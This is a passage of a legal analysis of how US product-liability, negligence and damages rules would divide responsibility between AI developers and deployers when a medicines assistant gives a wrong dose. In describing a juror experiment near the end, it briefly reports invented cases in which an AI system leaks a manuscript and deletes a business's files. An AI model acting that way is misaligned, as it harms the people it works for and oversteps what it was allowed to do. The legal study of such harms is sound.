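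They would begin by regulating developers and issuing voluntary guidance to both groups. If that proved inadequate, they would consider regulating firms that knowingly or intentionally made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards, or that had other reasons to think their changes had made the model unacceptably risky. Courts might draw a similar line in negligence cases, but a deployer that never tested its model should not escape liability just because it didn't know what its changes had done.

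Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, would put more responsibility on the fine-tuner. She argues that fine-tuning changes what a model can do and which risks it poses, so the law is wrong to treat it as an ordinary use of the model. In her view, liability should depend on who controls the model's capabilities. She also proposes a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, separate liability for the training data, an objective test of whether the fine-tuner should have foreseen new capabilities, and duties to disclose risks and keep records.

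Control is a sensible starting point for dividing liability for an open-weight model, because the fine-tuner chooses the data, runs the training and decides whether to release the result. It is less decisive when the developer runs the training and can block the finished model. The Waterbirds experiment also suggests that a party that controls the fine-tuning does not fully control the outcome. The record-keeping duty may be the most useful part of Zhang's proposal, because without records a court may be unable to tell what the fine-tuning changed.

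### Comparing the model before and after

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a downstream change to a model had caused concrete harm. They suggest this may be because it is difficult to prove that the change was responsible.

An expert can isolate the effect of fine-tuning with the repeated-question test used for a wrapped model, as long as the original and tuned models run with the same system prompt, tools and settings. Suppose the original model gives the wrong dose 4 times in 1,000 and the tuned model 90 times. If fine-tuning corrected none of the original model's errors, it accounts for 86 of the 90, or about 96%. A jury could easily conclude that fine-tuning probably caused the error at issue.

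Now suppose the original model gives the wrong dose 40 times in 1,000 and the tuned model 60 times. On the same assumption, fine-tuning accounts for only 20 of the 60 errors, or a third. In general, if the error rates before and after fine-tuning are *b* and *a*, the share due to fine-tuning is (*a* − *b*) / *a*. That share exceeds one half only when the error rate has more than doubled. Civil plaintiffs usually have to show that the fine-tuning more likely than not caused the error, and a smaller increase would not prove that by itself.

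The assumption may be wrong because fine-tuning can correct some old errors while adding new ones, so two models with similar error rates may fail for different reasons. The expert should also compare the models' answers and check whether the training examples contain the same mistake.

The comparison is only as good as the records behind it. The most important ones are:

- an exact copy of the original model, or a version number and digital fingerprint that identify it
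- the fine-tuned weights, the training examples and the training settings
- the prompt, tools and filters in use on the day of the injury
- the patient's conversation
- test results from before and after the change, with dates.

The fingerprint is especially important for open models. Williams and colleagues report that the online library Hugging Face hosts more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A deployer may have started from a copy that a stranger had already altered. Comparing the deployer's model with the developer's original would then make the stranger's changes look like the deployer's.

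Explanations from each firm are a poor substitute for testing the whole system. Hopkins and colleagues also simulated chains of small models, in 50 trials with 100 inputs each, and combined explanations of how each model had reached its result. The combined explanation generally became less like one produced with access to the entire system as the chain got longer.

Even a clear comparison may not be enough to prove negligence. A patient who says the developer tested too little must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan discusses the law professor Gabriel Weil's argument that this will often be too difficult because nobody can trace the cause through such an opaque system. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held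 that if an act was negligent because it increased the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happened, a jury could infer that the negligence caused it. This would help a patient who can show that the developer skipped an obvious test of medical answers, but not one whose evidence shows that the deployer's training introduced the error.

### The open-weight assistant

In version (c) of the example, the deployer fine-tuned a downloaded model on its own machines, without the developer's knowledge.

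The patient has a strong claim against the deployer, which chose the training data, knew that people would act on the answers, and could have tested the doses before launch. If the assistant counts as a product, the deployer is also strictly liable for its defects, including any inherited from the foundation model.

The claim against the developer depends mainly on how the original model compares with the tuned one. If the original rarely makes the error and the tuned model often does, the developer should win. New York's substantial modification rule would probably protect it. In California, the developer could not easily call fine-tuning unforeseeable, but it might not need that defence, because the patient would have little evidence that the model was defective when the developer published it. The developer also did not help integrate the model into the assistant. Its position is at least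 as good as that of the developer in Ramakrishnan's university example, since it had no particular reason to suspect this deployer of carelessness.

If the original model makes the same error about as often, the fine-tuning did not cause the problem and should not support any of the three defences. The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective or the developer negligent. A strict liability claim would also require the court to treat the model as a product that the developer distributed commercially. The patient might do better to argue that the developer carelessly published a model that it knew, or should have known, gave dangerous medical answers.

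The deployer should bear the whole $10 million unless the patient can reproduce the error in the original model. The original weights should usually be easy to obtain, but the patient will need the deployer's records to show what the deployer changed.

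## Warnings passed through a knowledgeable intermediary

Even a well-designed model can count as defective if nobody warned of its risks. Because the deployer stands between the developer and the patient, the developer may argue that it only had to warn the deployer, and did so. Two rules in American law support this argument. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. The sophisticated intermediary rule covers suppliers of other products, but the supplier must show that it reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on.

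### Drug makers, doctors and patients

A manufacturer ordinarily has to warn the people who use its product. Courts made prescription drugs an exception because a patient can get them only through a doctor. *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (O'Hern, 1999), a New Jersey Supreme Court decision, traces the phrase "learned intermediary" to *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals court case.

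Under the modern rule, set out in section 6(d) of the 1998 Restatement, a drug or device is not reasonably safe if its maker fails to give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to the doctors and other medical staff who could use the warnings to protect the patient. The maker must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that those professionals will be unable to do so. In an early example from 1968, involving a mass vaccination clinic, a federal appeals court held that the maker of a polio vaccine had to warn the people receiving it.

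*A New Intermediary* (2025), by Winston & Strawn, a law firm that defends manufacturers, gives three reasons for the doctrine. Doctors have the expertise to evaluate a drug's risks and benefits, they deal directly with the patient, and they can fit their advice to that patient's needs. California's highest court adds in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024) that a patient who received the technical information directly might be unable to evaluate it and might refuse a treatment that would save their life.

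In California, the manufacturer does not have to warn doctors about speculative risks or risks the medical profession already knows. If it gives the doctor an adequate warning and the doctor fails to pass it on, the patient has a claim against the doctor alone. If the warning was inadequate, the patient can still sue the manufacturer.

The doctrine applies only to claims about warnings. A patient can still argue that a manufacturer made or designed a drug badly, even if the manufacturer fully warned the doctor. Similarly, a developer's warning to the deployer would not be a complete defense to a claim that the model's design was defective.

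### Advertising to patients

*Perez* concerned Norplant, a contraceptive made up of six small capsules that doctors implanted under the skin of the upper arm. According to the plaintiffs, Wyeth began advertising it heavily in 1991, on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*. The advertisements praised Norplant's convenience and mentioned none of its risks, which included pain and permanent scarring from removing the capsules. In one study the plaintiffs cited, a third of women had difficulty with removal. Wyeth's defence was that it had warned doctors, and the lower courts ruled in its favour.

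The New Jersey Supreme Court reversed 5–2. O'Hern identified four assumptions behind the doctrine: courts should not interfere between doctor and patient, the patient's informed consent is unnecessary, manufacturers cannot communicate with patients, and the subject is too complex for patients. He thought advertising to consumers contradicted all four, partly because a company that can advertise a drug to patients can also warn them of its dangers.

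Under *Perez*, a manufacturer that markets a drug directly to patients can be liable if its advertising does not adequately warn them. If its warnings comply with the Food and Drug Administration's rules, it gets a rebuttable presumption in its favour. The doctor may be liable too, and the jury can divide responsibility for the harm between the two. The dissenters objected that New Jersey's legislature had already written the learned intermediary doctrine into its product liability statute.

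West Virginia's highest court went further eight years later and rejected the doctrine altogether. Nancy Gellner died suddenly on her third day of taking Propulsid, which her doctor had prescribed and given her as samples. Her estate sued the doctor and the manufacturer. The manufacturer said that her other conditions and medicines made the drug unsuitable for her, and that it had adequately warned her doctor.

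Other courts had counted as many as 48 states that applied or recognised the learned intermediary doctrine. In *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, Chief Justice Davis (2007) counted only 22 that had adopted it through their highest court or by statute, excluding lower court decisions and federal predictions of state law. She held that drug manufacturers have the same duty to warn consumers as other manufacturers.

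Maynard (2007) agreed in a separate opinion in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*. He imagined a small-town doctor who prescribes a heavily advertised drug. Under the doctrine, the doctor would remain a defendant in the patient's lawsuit, but the manufacturer would not. A small deployer that is sued alongside one of the largest AI companies might raise the same objection.

A later statute, West Virginia Code's *Adequate Pharmaceutical Warnings; Limiting Civil Liability for Manufacturers or Sellers* (2022), superseded *Karl* by expressly adopting the learned intermediary doctrine for claims about warnings. According to Drug & Device Law, a defence-side blog, there are now precedents for the doctrine in all fifty states. The advertising exception has had less success. According to the Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule*,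 which is critical of both rulings, no other state followed *Perez* until *Karl*, and *Karl* used the argument about advertising in a case that involved no advertising.

### Would a better warning have changed anything?

A patient who proves that a warning was inadequate must still prove that a better one would have prevented the injury. After at least nine drugs had failed to help her severe depression, Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, in which a doctor passes a brief current through the patient's head to cause a seizure. She said she had heard only about the risk of short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia. She sued Somatics, which made the device.

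The plaintiff's doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning, so a federal trial judge ruled for Somatics. The federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether that testimony was enough to defeat the claim.

Groban held that a patient need not show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's recommendation. The patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the warning, and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have declined the treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. The court chose this objective test because injured patients tend to believe they would have refused. Groban acknowledged that few prudent people would decline a last-resort treatment that their doctor thought necessary to save their life.

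Somatics said that no warning in the material it sent Himes's doctor could have made a difference, because he had never read any of it. The court declined to decide whether an unread warning breaks the chain of causation, or how a doctor's negligence in reading or communicating warnings would affect the analysis. These open questions are likely to matter more for AI.

The defence-side writer Boranian says plaintiffs have already tried to stretch the decision. Causation remains a serious obstacle for them. Hollingsworth's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026) describes how a suit against Eli Lilly over a stroke failed in a federal appeals court in March 2026 because the plaintiff had not proved causation under the doctrine.

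### The rule for asbestos and ski bindings

Outside medicine, courts start from section 388 of the Second Restatement, published in 1965. Comment n covers a supplier that warns its buyer and relies on the buyer to warn everyone else. The supplier satisfies its duty to warn only if this gives reasonable assurance that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it. Courts weigh the seriousness and likelihood of the harm against the burden of warning those people directly.

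In a 1990 California case, a skier fell and his bindings did not release. The manufacturer knew its bindings were incompatible with certain untreated plastic boots. It had warned the rental shop and explained how to recognise and treat those boots, but had not warned individual skiers. The manufacturer won, largely because it had no effective way to reach the skiers and the shop had its own legal duty to warn them.

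The Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) is a harder case. In the 1970s Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest maker of asbestos products in the United States. Traces of crocidolite got into Johns-Manville's cement pipe because the company recycled scraps from other products. Between 1969 and 1979 William Webb, a warehouse worker and driver, handled the pipe, which left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer.

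A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and the rest to others. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that such a knowledgeable buyer needed no warning. The Supreme Court of California sided with the jury. It held that a supplier using this defence must prove two things:

- It adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
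- It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product.

A jury usually decides whether the supplier reasonably relied on the buyer to warn users. The answer depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could feasibly and effectively warn users itself.

Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was dangerous, and it had its own research department. But no evidence showed that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other kinds of asbestos, and one of Special Electric's salesmen had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

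Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but would have made the test stricter. She objected to protecting a supplier that gives no warning and knows only that its buyer *should* be aware of a danger. Warning a direct buyer is a small burden. If each firm can assume that the next one already knows, she reasoned, the whole chain may stay silent. She also doubted that suppliers of raw materials still cannot reach the eventual users, given two decades of advances in information technology.

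The sophisticated intermediary rule protects suppliers less than the learned intermediary doctrine does because of who bears the burden of proof. In California, the learned intermediary doctrine defines whom a drug manufacturer must warn, so the patient must prove that the warning to the doctor was inadequate. The sophisticated intermediary rule is a defence, so the supplier must prove every part of it. A supplier with poor records will often fail to do so.

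Raw material suppliers in California can also rely on the component supplier rule. A court held that a silicone supplier did not have to warn patients about breast implants, even though it knew how its customer was using the silicone. The rule protects a supplier only if, among other conditions, the material is not inherently dangerous and the buyer substantially changes it. A developer would have trouble meeting the latter condition if the deployer built a product around the model without changing it.

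Indiana has extended a related rule beyond warnings. In *Brewer v. PACCAR*, the case about the reversing truck, Rush allowed the manufacturer to defend against a claim that its design lacked safety features by pointing to the buyer's sophistication. The jury would consider how complex and dangerous the finished product was, and whether the buyer could have added the features itself. A developer in Indiana could therefore argue that a capable deployer should have added its own dosing check.

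### Does a deployer know enough?

No court appears to have decided whether the learned intermediary doctrine or the sophisticated intermediary rule covers an AI tool. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on patient injuries from AI tools. Holland & Knight (2026) treats the doctrine's application to medical software that changes through updates as an open question.

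The pending lawsuits may not settle this question, because many involve people who used a developer's own chatbot without a professional in between. For example, Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. But ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* warns that theories like those in *Winters v. OpenAI* could also be used against health care providers that deploy AI tools.

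A typical deployer is a poor match for the doctor in the drug cases because it doesn't decide whether each answer suits the patient who asked. A software company that sells a medicines assistant may employ pharmacists with some of the doctor's expertise, but they would help design the product and would not see each patient's question. The sophisticated intermediary rule fits better because it doesn't require a professional relationship.

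Under *Webb*, the deployer would have to know about the specific danger. Most deployers know that language models sometimes invent facts, just as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was harmful. But they wouldn't know from this that a particular model tends to confuse milligrams with micrograms, which would make a dose wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the developer has seen this in testing, it should tell the deployer. A developer that never tested doses may still be liable, since strict liability in California extends to risks that were knowable when the product was distributed. The patient could argue that a simple test would have revealed the problem.

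*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) discusses lawyers who file documents citing cases that an AI tool invented. It argues that fabrication can follow predictably from a model's architecture and the text it receives, so a lawyer cannot call it an unimaginable surprise. A developer could use this argument to show that a professional buyer should have known the risk. But the argument also works against the developer, because if fabrication is predictable, the firm that built the model is best placed to predict when it will happen.

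The deployer also depends on the developer for much of its information. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) points out that companies keep the workings of their AI systems confidential and that people supervising a system often don't know how it can fail. A deployer can test a model through an API, but this shows only how the model responded to the prompts the deployer thought to try.

### System cards and usage policies

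Developers often publish a system card with a new model that describes how they tested it and what problems they found. A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with it. A developer would probably offer both as evidence that it warned the deployer. No court has decided whether these documents are adequate warnings, but *Webb* suggests what a jury would look for.

A deployer learns little from a warning that the model can make mistakes. The label that Johns-Manville required on its asbestos was similarly general, warning that breathing asbestos dust could cause serious harm without distinguishing crocidolite from the safer kinds. A more useful system card would report, for instance, that the model gave an unsafe dose in 3% of test questions about children's medicines, usually because it confused two units. A deployer that read this would know which answers to check and how.

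The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. A developer that offers an API has an account for every direct customer, so it can send each one a notice and record who opened it. It may have to send new notices when it updates the model, since an update can introduce a weakness missing from the original system card.

A developer's marketing can weaken even a careful warning. If its sales staff tell a deployer that the model is as reliable as a pharmacist, the deployer may reasonably give less weight to a system card that suggests otherwise. Special Electric's defence was weakened in a similar way by what its salesman said.

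California's highest court has noted that warning people about obvious dangers can lead them to ignore warnings in general. Hogan Lovells says developers have to disclose limitations and uncertainty without overstating the risk or making the tool useless. A notice under every answer telling users to consult a professional may protect nobody if they see it hundreds of times.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems advising professionals include warnings in their answers. A system would state how confident it is, cite its sources and flag questions on which it had little training data. A professional who received this information would remain responsible for checking the answer. If the system hid its uncertainty or presented speculation as fact, the developer could be liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on.

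Confidence scores are a better form of warning than a system card because they show the user which answers to doubt. They work only if they are accurate. A high score on a wrong dose would be worse than no score, since it would discourage a pharmacist from checking.

A usage policy mainly gives the deployer instructions. A rule against giving medical advice without professional review, for example, may not explain the danger. Such a rule can still help the developer. Hogan Lovells describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a case about software for preventing heart disease. Under the licence, the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care in negligence on those matters.

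A developer could write a similar clause for the medicines assistant. But unlike a clinic, which has staff who can interpret a scan, a software company may have nobody qualified to review a dose. If the developer knows this, the clause is weak evidence that it reasonably expected a review. The clause would also be weak evidence if the developer kept serving a product that plainly broke its policy.

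### When the deployer passes nothing on

Suppose the developer gives the deployer a specific warning about doses and the deployer never passes it on to patients. A drug manufacturer in that position would normally not be liable, because the patient's claim would be against the doctor who withheld the warning. A developer relying on the sophisticated intermediary rule would have to show that it had good reason to expect the deployer to pass the warning on.

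The deployer's own legal duty to warn its customers helps the developer, because a supplier can generally assume that its buyer will obey the law. But the supplier cannot ignore facts that suggest the buyer will not. The Supreme Court of California also said that a buyer may have an incentive to withhold a warning that would make its product less attractive. A deployer that advertises instant, definite answers has an obvious reason not to tell patients that some doses will be wrong.

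A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have clear evidence that the deployer isn't passing on its warnings. The deployer might have used the system prompt to forbid the assistant to mention uncertainty, or the assistant might have been giving doses without any caution for months. It is unclear whether a court would expect the developer to look for this evidence, especially if it has promised customers not to read their conversations. But if the developer's staff reviewed the account and saw the problem, the developer would find it hard to argue that it still reasonably relied on the deployer.

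The strongest argument against the developer is that it can often reach the patient. Special Electric's asbestos passed through a factory and two distributors before Webb touched it, and a label on the original bag could not have followed it. But a model generates the text that the patient reads. The developer can train it to add a caution to any answer containing a dose, or require deployers to display a notice and check their apps for it. Cantil-Sakauye's point about information technology is therefore much more persuasive when applied to a model offered through an API than to asbestos.

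This has limits, because the deployer can instruct the model to leave out the caution, or remove it with its own software before the patient sees the answer. A caution that suits a patient may also be a nuisance to a pharmacist. The developer could let deployers switch the caution off only if they confirm that a professional reviews the answers, which would also give the developer evidence of actual reliance.

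A developer that publishes its weights cannot do most of this. It can train the model to give cautions, but anyone can remove them, and it has no contact with the patients. That makes its reliance on deployers look more reasonable. But in version (c) it does not know that the deployer exists, so it knows nothing about the deployer's reliability and could hardly claim to have relied on that company in particular. It would have to argue that it relied on people who download the model to read the documentation. *Webb* does not address suppliers that give their products to strangers.

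If the deployer never opened the system card, the developer might argue, as Somatics did about Himes's doctor, that a better warning would have changed nothing. Accepting this argument without qualification would reward developers for putting warnings where nobody reads them. A court could avoid that result by considering where and how the warning was given when deciding whether it was adequate.

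### Staff who approve without checking

Even a deployer that employs professionals may not get independent judgment from them. Tschider describes several reasons for having a "human in the loop," a person who takes part in an AI system's individual decisions. Some systems need a person to operate them, and a person can step in when a system malfunctions. But a company can also use a person to absorb the blame when the system causes harm.

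Tschider argues that this last use can prevent courts from examining an unsafe product at all. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and they know less about the system than the company that made it. She proposes legislation that would move responsibility from the people supervising AI to those who design, train and test it.

Section 6(d) already allows a similar argument. A drug manufacturer must warn the patient directly if it has reason to know that the professional won't be in a position to reduce the risk. A court could reason the same way about a hospital where one pharmacist has to approve 600 of the assistant's answers in an eight-hour shift. The pharmacist has the necessary training but only 48 seconds per answer, even without breaks, to read the patient's record and check the dose.

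The supplier's responsibility should depend on what it knew and how it designed the product. The deployer may have logs showing that pharmacists approve nearly every answer within a few seconds, or it may have put a large "approve" button next to an answer with no source. Either would give it reason to doubt that warning pharmacists protects patients. The foundation model's developer would usually know much less about the hospital, though it might learn something from the deployer's complaints or requests for help.

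Not every professional who fails to check should be excused. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* points out that a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced the draft. It is reasonable to treat a pharmacist the same way if they had enough time and information to check but did not. Suppliers could not sensibly sell tools to professionals if they had to assume those professionals would ignore their duties.

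### The pharmacist and the patient

A warning through an intermediary makes the most sense in version (d), where the deployer sells the assistant to hospitals and pharmacists check each answer. Section 6(d) covers "other health care providers" as well as prescribers, so a pharmacist could qualify. But the section applies to prescription drugs and medical devices, and the assistant might be neither. Even if it is neither, a court could still apply the sophisticated intermediary rule.

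A hospital pharmacist has the expertise to recognise a bad dose and can adapt the answer to the patient's other medicines. The pharmacist may never meet the patient, so their relationship may be weaker than the one between doctor and patient. That seems to matter less for a dosing error than for a treatment with serious side effects, because the pharmacist only needs to catch the error and the patient isn't deciding whether to accept a known risk.

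Before a warning reaches the pharmacist, the developer must tell the deployer about the model's weakness with doses, and the deployer must tell the hospital. Cantil-Sakauye's concern about silence along a chain applies here because the developer might assume that the deployer, a medical software company, had tested the doses, and the deployer might assume that every pharmacist would recalculate them.

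If the developer and deployer each passed on a specific warning, and the assistant showed the source of every dose, the patient's failure-to-warn claims against both would probably fail. The hospital could then be liable for the pharmacist's negligence. If the pharmacists received only a general instruction to verify answers, the patient would have a better claim. An expert could testify that a pharmacist who knew about the confusion between units would have checked the units first. The RISE Act, a federal bill, would separately protect developers of tools used by professionals.

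In version (a), the patient reads the answer on a screen and acts on it. The deployer sells directly to patients, so it has no intermediary to rely on and has to warn them itself. Under *Webb*, the developer needs to show that it told the deployer about the specific risk, or knew that the deployer already understood it, and that it had good reason to expect patients to receive a warning. Relying on the deployer is harder to justify here because the potential injury is serious and the developer could easily add a caution to the answer.

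The developer's own advertising could weaken its position further. If it promoted the model to the public as a source of health advice, the patient could borrow the reasoning of *Perez*. This would extend a rule that few states have adopted for drugs, but the comparison is natural because a company that tells the public to trust its model with medical questions can't easily claim it has no way to warn them of the risks.

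Winston & Strawn raise the possibility that an AI system could itself become a learned intermediary between a drug's manufacturer and the patient. The manufacturer would warn the AI system, perhaps in a format designed for software, and would have no further duty to the patient. They argue that doctors are intermediaries because they know more than patients, and an AI system might too. But the doctrine also relies on the patient being able to sue a doctor who fails to pass on a warning. An AI system owes no duties and has no money, so the argument would work only if the deployer or developer accepted similar legal responsibility for its answers.

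The patient in version (a) still has to prove that a warning would have prevented the injury. A specific message, such as one saying that the assistant sometimes confuses units and that a pharmacist should confirm the dose, might well have led a careful person to call a pharmacist, while the usual line about possible mistakes might not have. California's objective test may not apply, because Groban limited it to prescription drugs and medical devices. If a court instead accepted the patient's own account of what they would have done, causation would be easier to prove.

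## Dividing the damages between developer and deployer

Suppose the patient has sued over the wrong dose and proved both the developer and the deployer liable. The court must then decide how much of the $10 million each firm owes. If the deployer can't pay its share, state rules on dividing damages determine whether the developer or the patient bears the shortfall. Afterwards the two firms can argue between themselves over who bears the loss, usually based on their contract.

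### The jury's percentages

The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose it puts 30% on the developer, which released the model without testing it on doses, and 60% on the deployer, which knew that patients would act on the answers but added no dosing check. The remaining 10% goes to the patient, who did not compare the answer with the label on the packet.

Juries already divide fault this way between suppliers and manufacturers, as one did in the asbestos case *Webb v. Special Electric*. At an early stage of *Brewer v. PACCAR*, Indiana's Court of Appeals held that the supplier of the truck kit and the firm that completed the truck could both be responsible, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Reversal*.

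Computer logs may provide some of the evidence for the percentages. *Acting with AI* recommends using the record of an interaction to find where an AI system departed from what its user had authorised. In the medicines example, logs might show that the model's original answer contained a caution and that the deployer's software removed it.

Next, the court takes account of the patient's own fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from comparative negligence, which reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault. The patient could then recover up to $9 million. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which a handful of states keep, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing.

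Many states compromise by barring the claim only when the victim's fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. With a 50% threshold, a patient who was 49% at fault could recover $5.1 million, and one who was 50% at fault would get nothing.

### When the deployer cannot pay

Assume the state uses comparative negligence and the deployer has only $1 million. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The developer pays $3 million. The deployer owes $6 million but pays $1 million, so the patient collects $4 million.

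Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $9 million from either firm. The deployer pays its $1 million and the developer pays the other $8 million.

Neither result matches the jury's percentages, because either the patient or the developer has to absorb the $5 million that the deployer owes and doesn't have. Several liability leaves the patient, who was 10% at fault, with $6 million of the loss, while joint and several liability makes the developer, which was 30% at fault, pay $8 million.

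Some states impose joint and several liability only on a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 51%. This does not help the patient here, because the deployer, which is over the threshold, has no more money, and the developer, which is under it, still owes only $3 million.

A threshold can also make a single percentage point of fault change the recovery by millions of dollars. The patient would collect $6 million if the jury had put 50% on the developer and 40% on the deployer, but the full $9 million if it had put 51% on the developer and 39% on the deployer.

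Pennsylvania's threshold is 60%. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. Because the employer was also liable for the employee's share, the court added the two and held the employer jointly and severally liable, since the combined 64% exceeded the threshold. A court could likewise add the pharmacist's share to the hospital's in version (d).

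Other states redistribute the uncollectible share, usually in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the court treated the insolvent party as if it had never been involved, so two defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault took on 20% and 80% of the damages. The court rejected an equal split. A plaintiff who was partly at fault may also have to bear some of the uncollectible share, as a driver did in *Ambriz v. Kress*.

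In the medicines case, the developer was three times as much at fault as the patient, so it would pay $3.75 million of the missing $5 million. The patient would lose the other $1.25 million.

| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Joint and several liability from 51% of the fault | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
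| Proportional redistribution, including the patient | $6.75 million | $1 million | $7.75 million |
| Joint and several liability | $8 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Contributory negligence, whichever rule applies between defendants | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Contribution and indemnity

A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which is called contribution. The developer that paid $8 million under joint and several liability had a share of only $3 million, so it can claim $5 million from the deployer. That claim is worth nothing if the deployer has already paid its last $1 million to the patient.

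If the deployer were solvent, the patient could collect all $9 million from the developer, and the developer could then recover $6 million from the deployer. Each firm would pay its own share, as under several liability. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most when one defendant cannot pay or is hard to sue.

Indemnity can move the entire cost from one firm to another. Courts have traditionally allowed a careful seller that is liable only for passing on a defective product to recover everything from the manufacturer. A deployer might seek indemnity if it had tested the doses thoroughly and the error came from a hidden flaw in the model. The deployer in the worked example was careless, so it could seek only contribution unless its contract gave it more.

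### Where jurors put the blame on the AI

All of these calculations start from the jury's percentages. Jurors may want to blame the AI itself, but the law does not let them because an AI system is not a legal person and has no money. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whom jurors blame instead.

The participants were 199 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each judged two of four invented cases. In the first, someone used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the second, a man passed an AI's weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems. In the third, an AI system leaked an author's manuscript after an editor had used the system on it. In the fourth, an AI system deleted a business's files.

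Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the person using the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some of the rules on dividing damages and divided the fault a third time, while an on-screen calculator showed how much each party might have to pay.

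In the first phase, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks put some fault on the AI in at least one case. People who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

Three participants who began with the same division in the manuscript case reallocated the AI's share differently. Each had put 10% on the victim, 40% on the deployer, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another spread it roughly in proportion, raising the victim's share to 12%, the deployer's to 47% and the user's to 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the deployer's to 30%.

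Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. Assuming the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, they found leakage in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). But that figure includes people who just scaled up all the remaining shares in proportion. The victim or the user received more blame than proportional scaling would give them in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changed people's view of who was responsible, though it rests on a small number of answers.

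The weight-loss case is the closest to the medicines assistant, and its result should worry a patient's lawyer. With the AI excluded, participants assigned an average of 64% of the fault to the victim, who had ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor. That share would bar the claim completely in a state with a 50% threshold. The deployer in the weight-loss case did nothing to cause the harm, which makes the case much more favourable to the deployer than the medicines example. Even so, a caution on the patient's screen could increase the patient's share of the fault as well as defeat a claim about warnings.

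Participants were more consistent about who was most at fault than about exact percentages. The researchers asked whether each party had contributed to the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When one party ranked above another on these answers, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. This inconsistency is a problem for any rule under which millions of dollars depend on whether a party's share is 50% or 51%.

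Few participants changed their findings to get around a threshold. After learning about a rule with a threshold, they crossed it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. None of the four rules alone had a statistically clear effect, but together they moved the results about four percentage points in the victim's favour.

Some changes were suspiciously exact. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the case. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. None of those who explained crossing a threshold mentioned the money. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where this would bar the claim. Actual jurors, who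 have met the victim and deliberated together, may respond more strongly than people filling in an online survey.

### Why the developer's share matters to the patient

The experiment did not include a separate developer, so it cannot show how jurors would divide fault between the firm that trained a model and the firm that built a product on it. Nguyen and colleagues see that division as mainly a matter of contract, because both firms are probably corporations that can negotiate how to share the risk beforehand or settle the question after someone is hurt.

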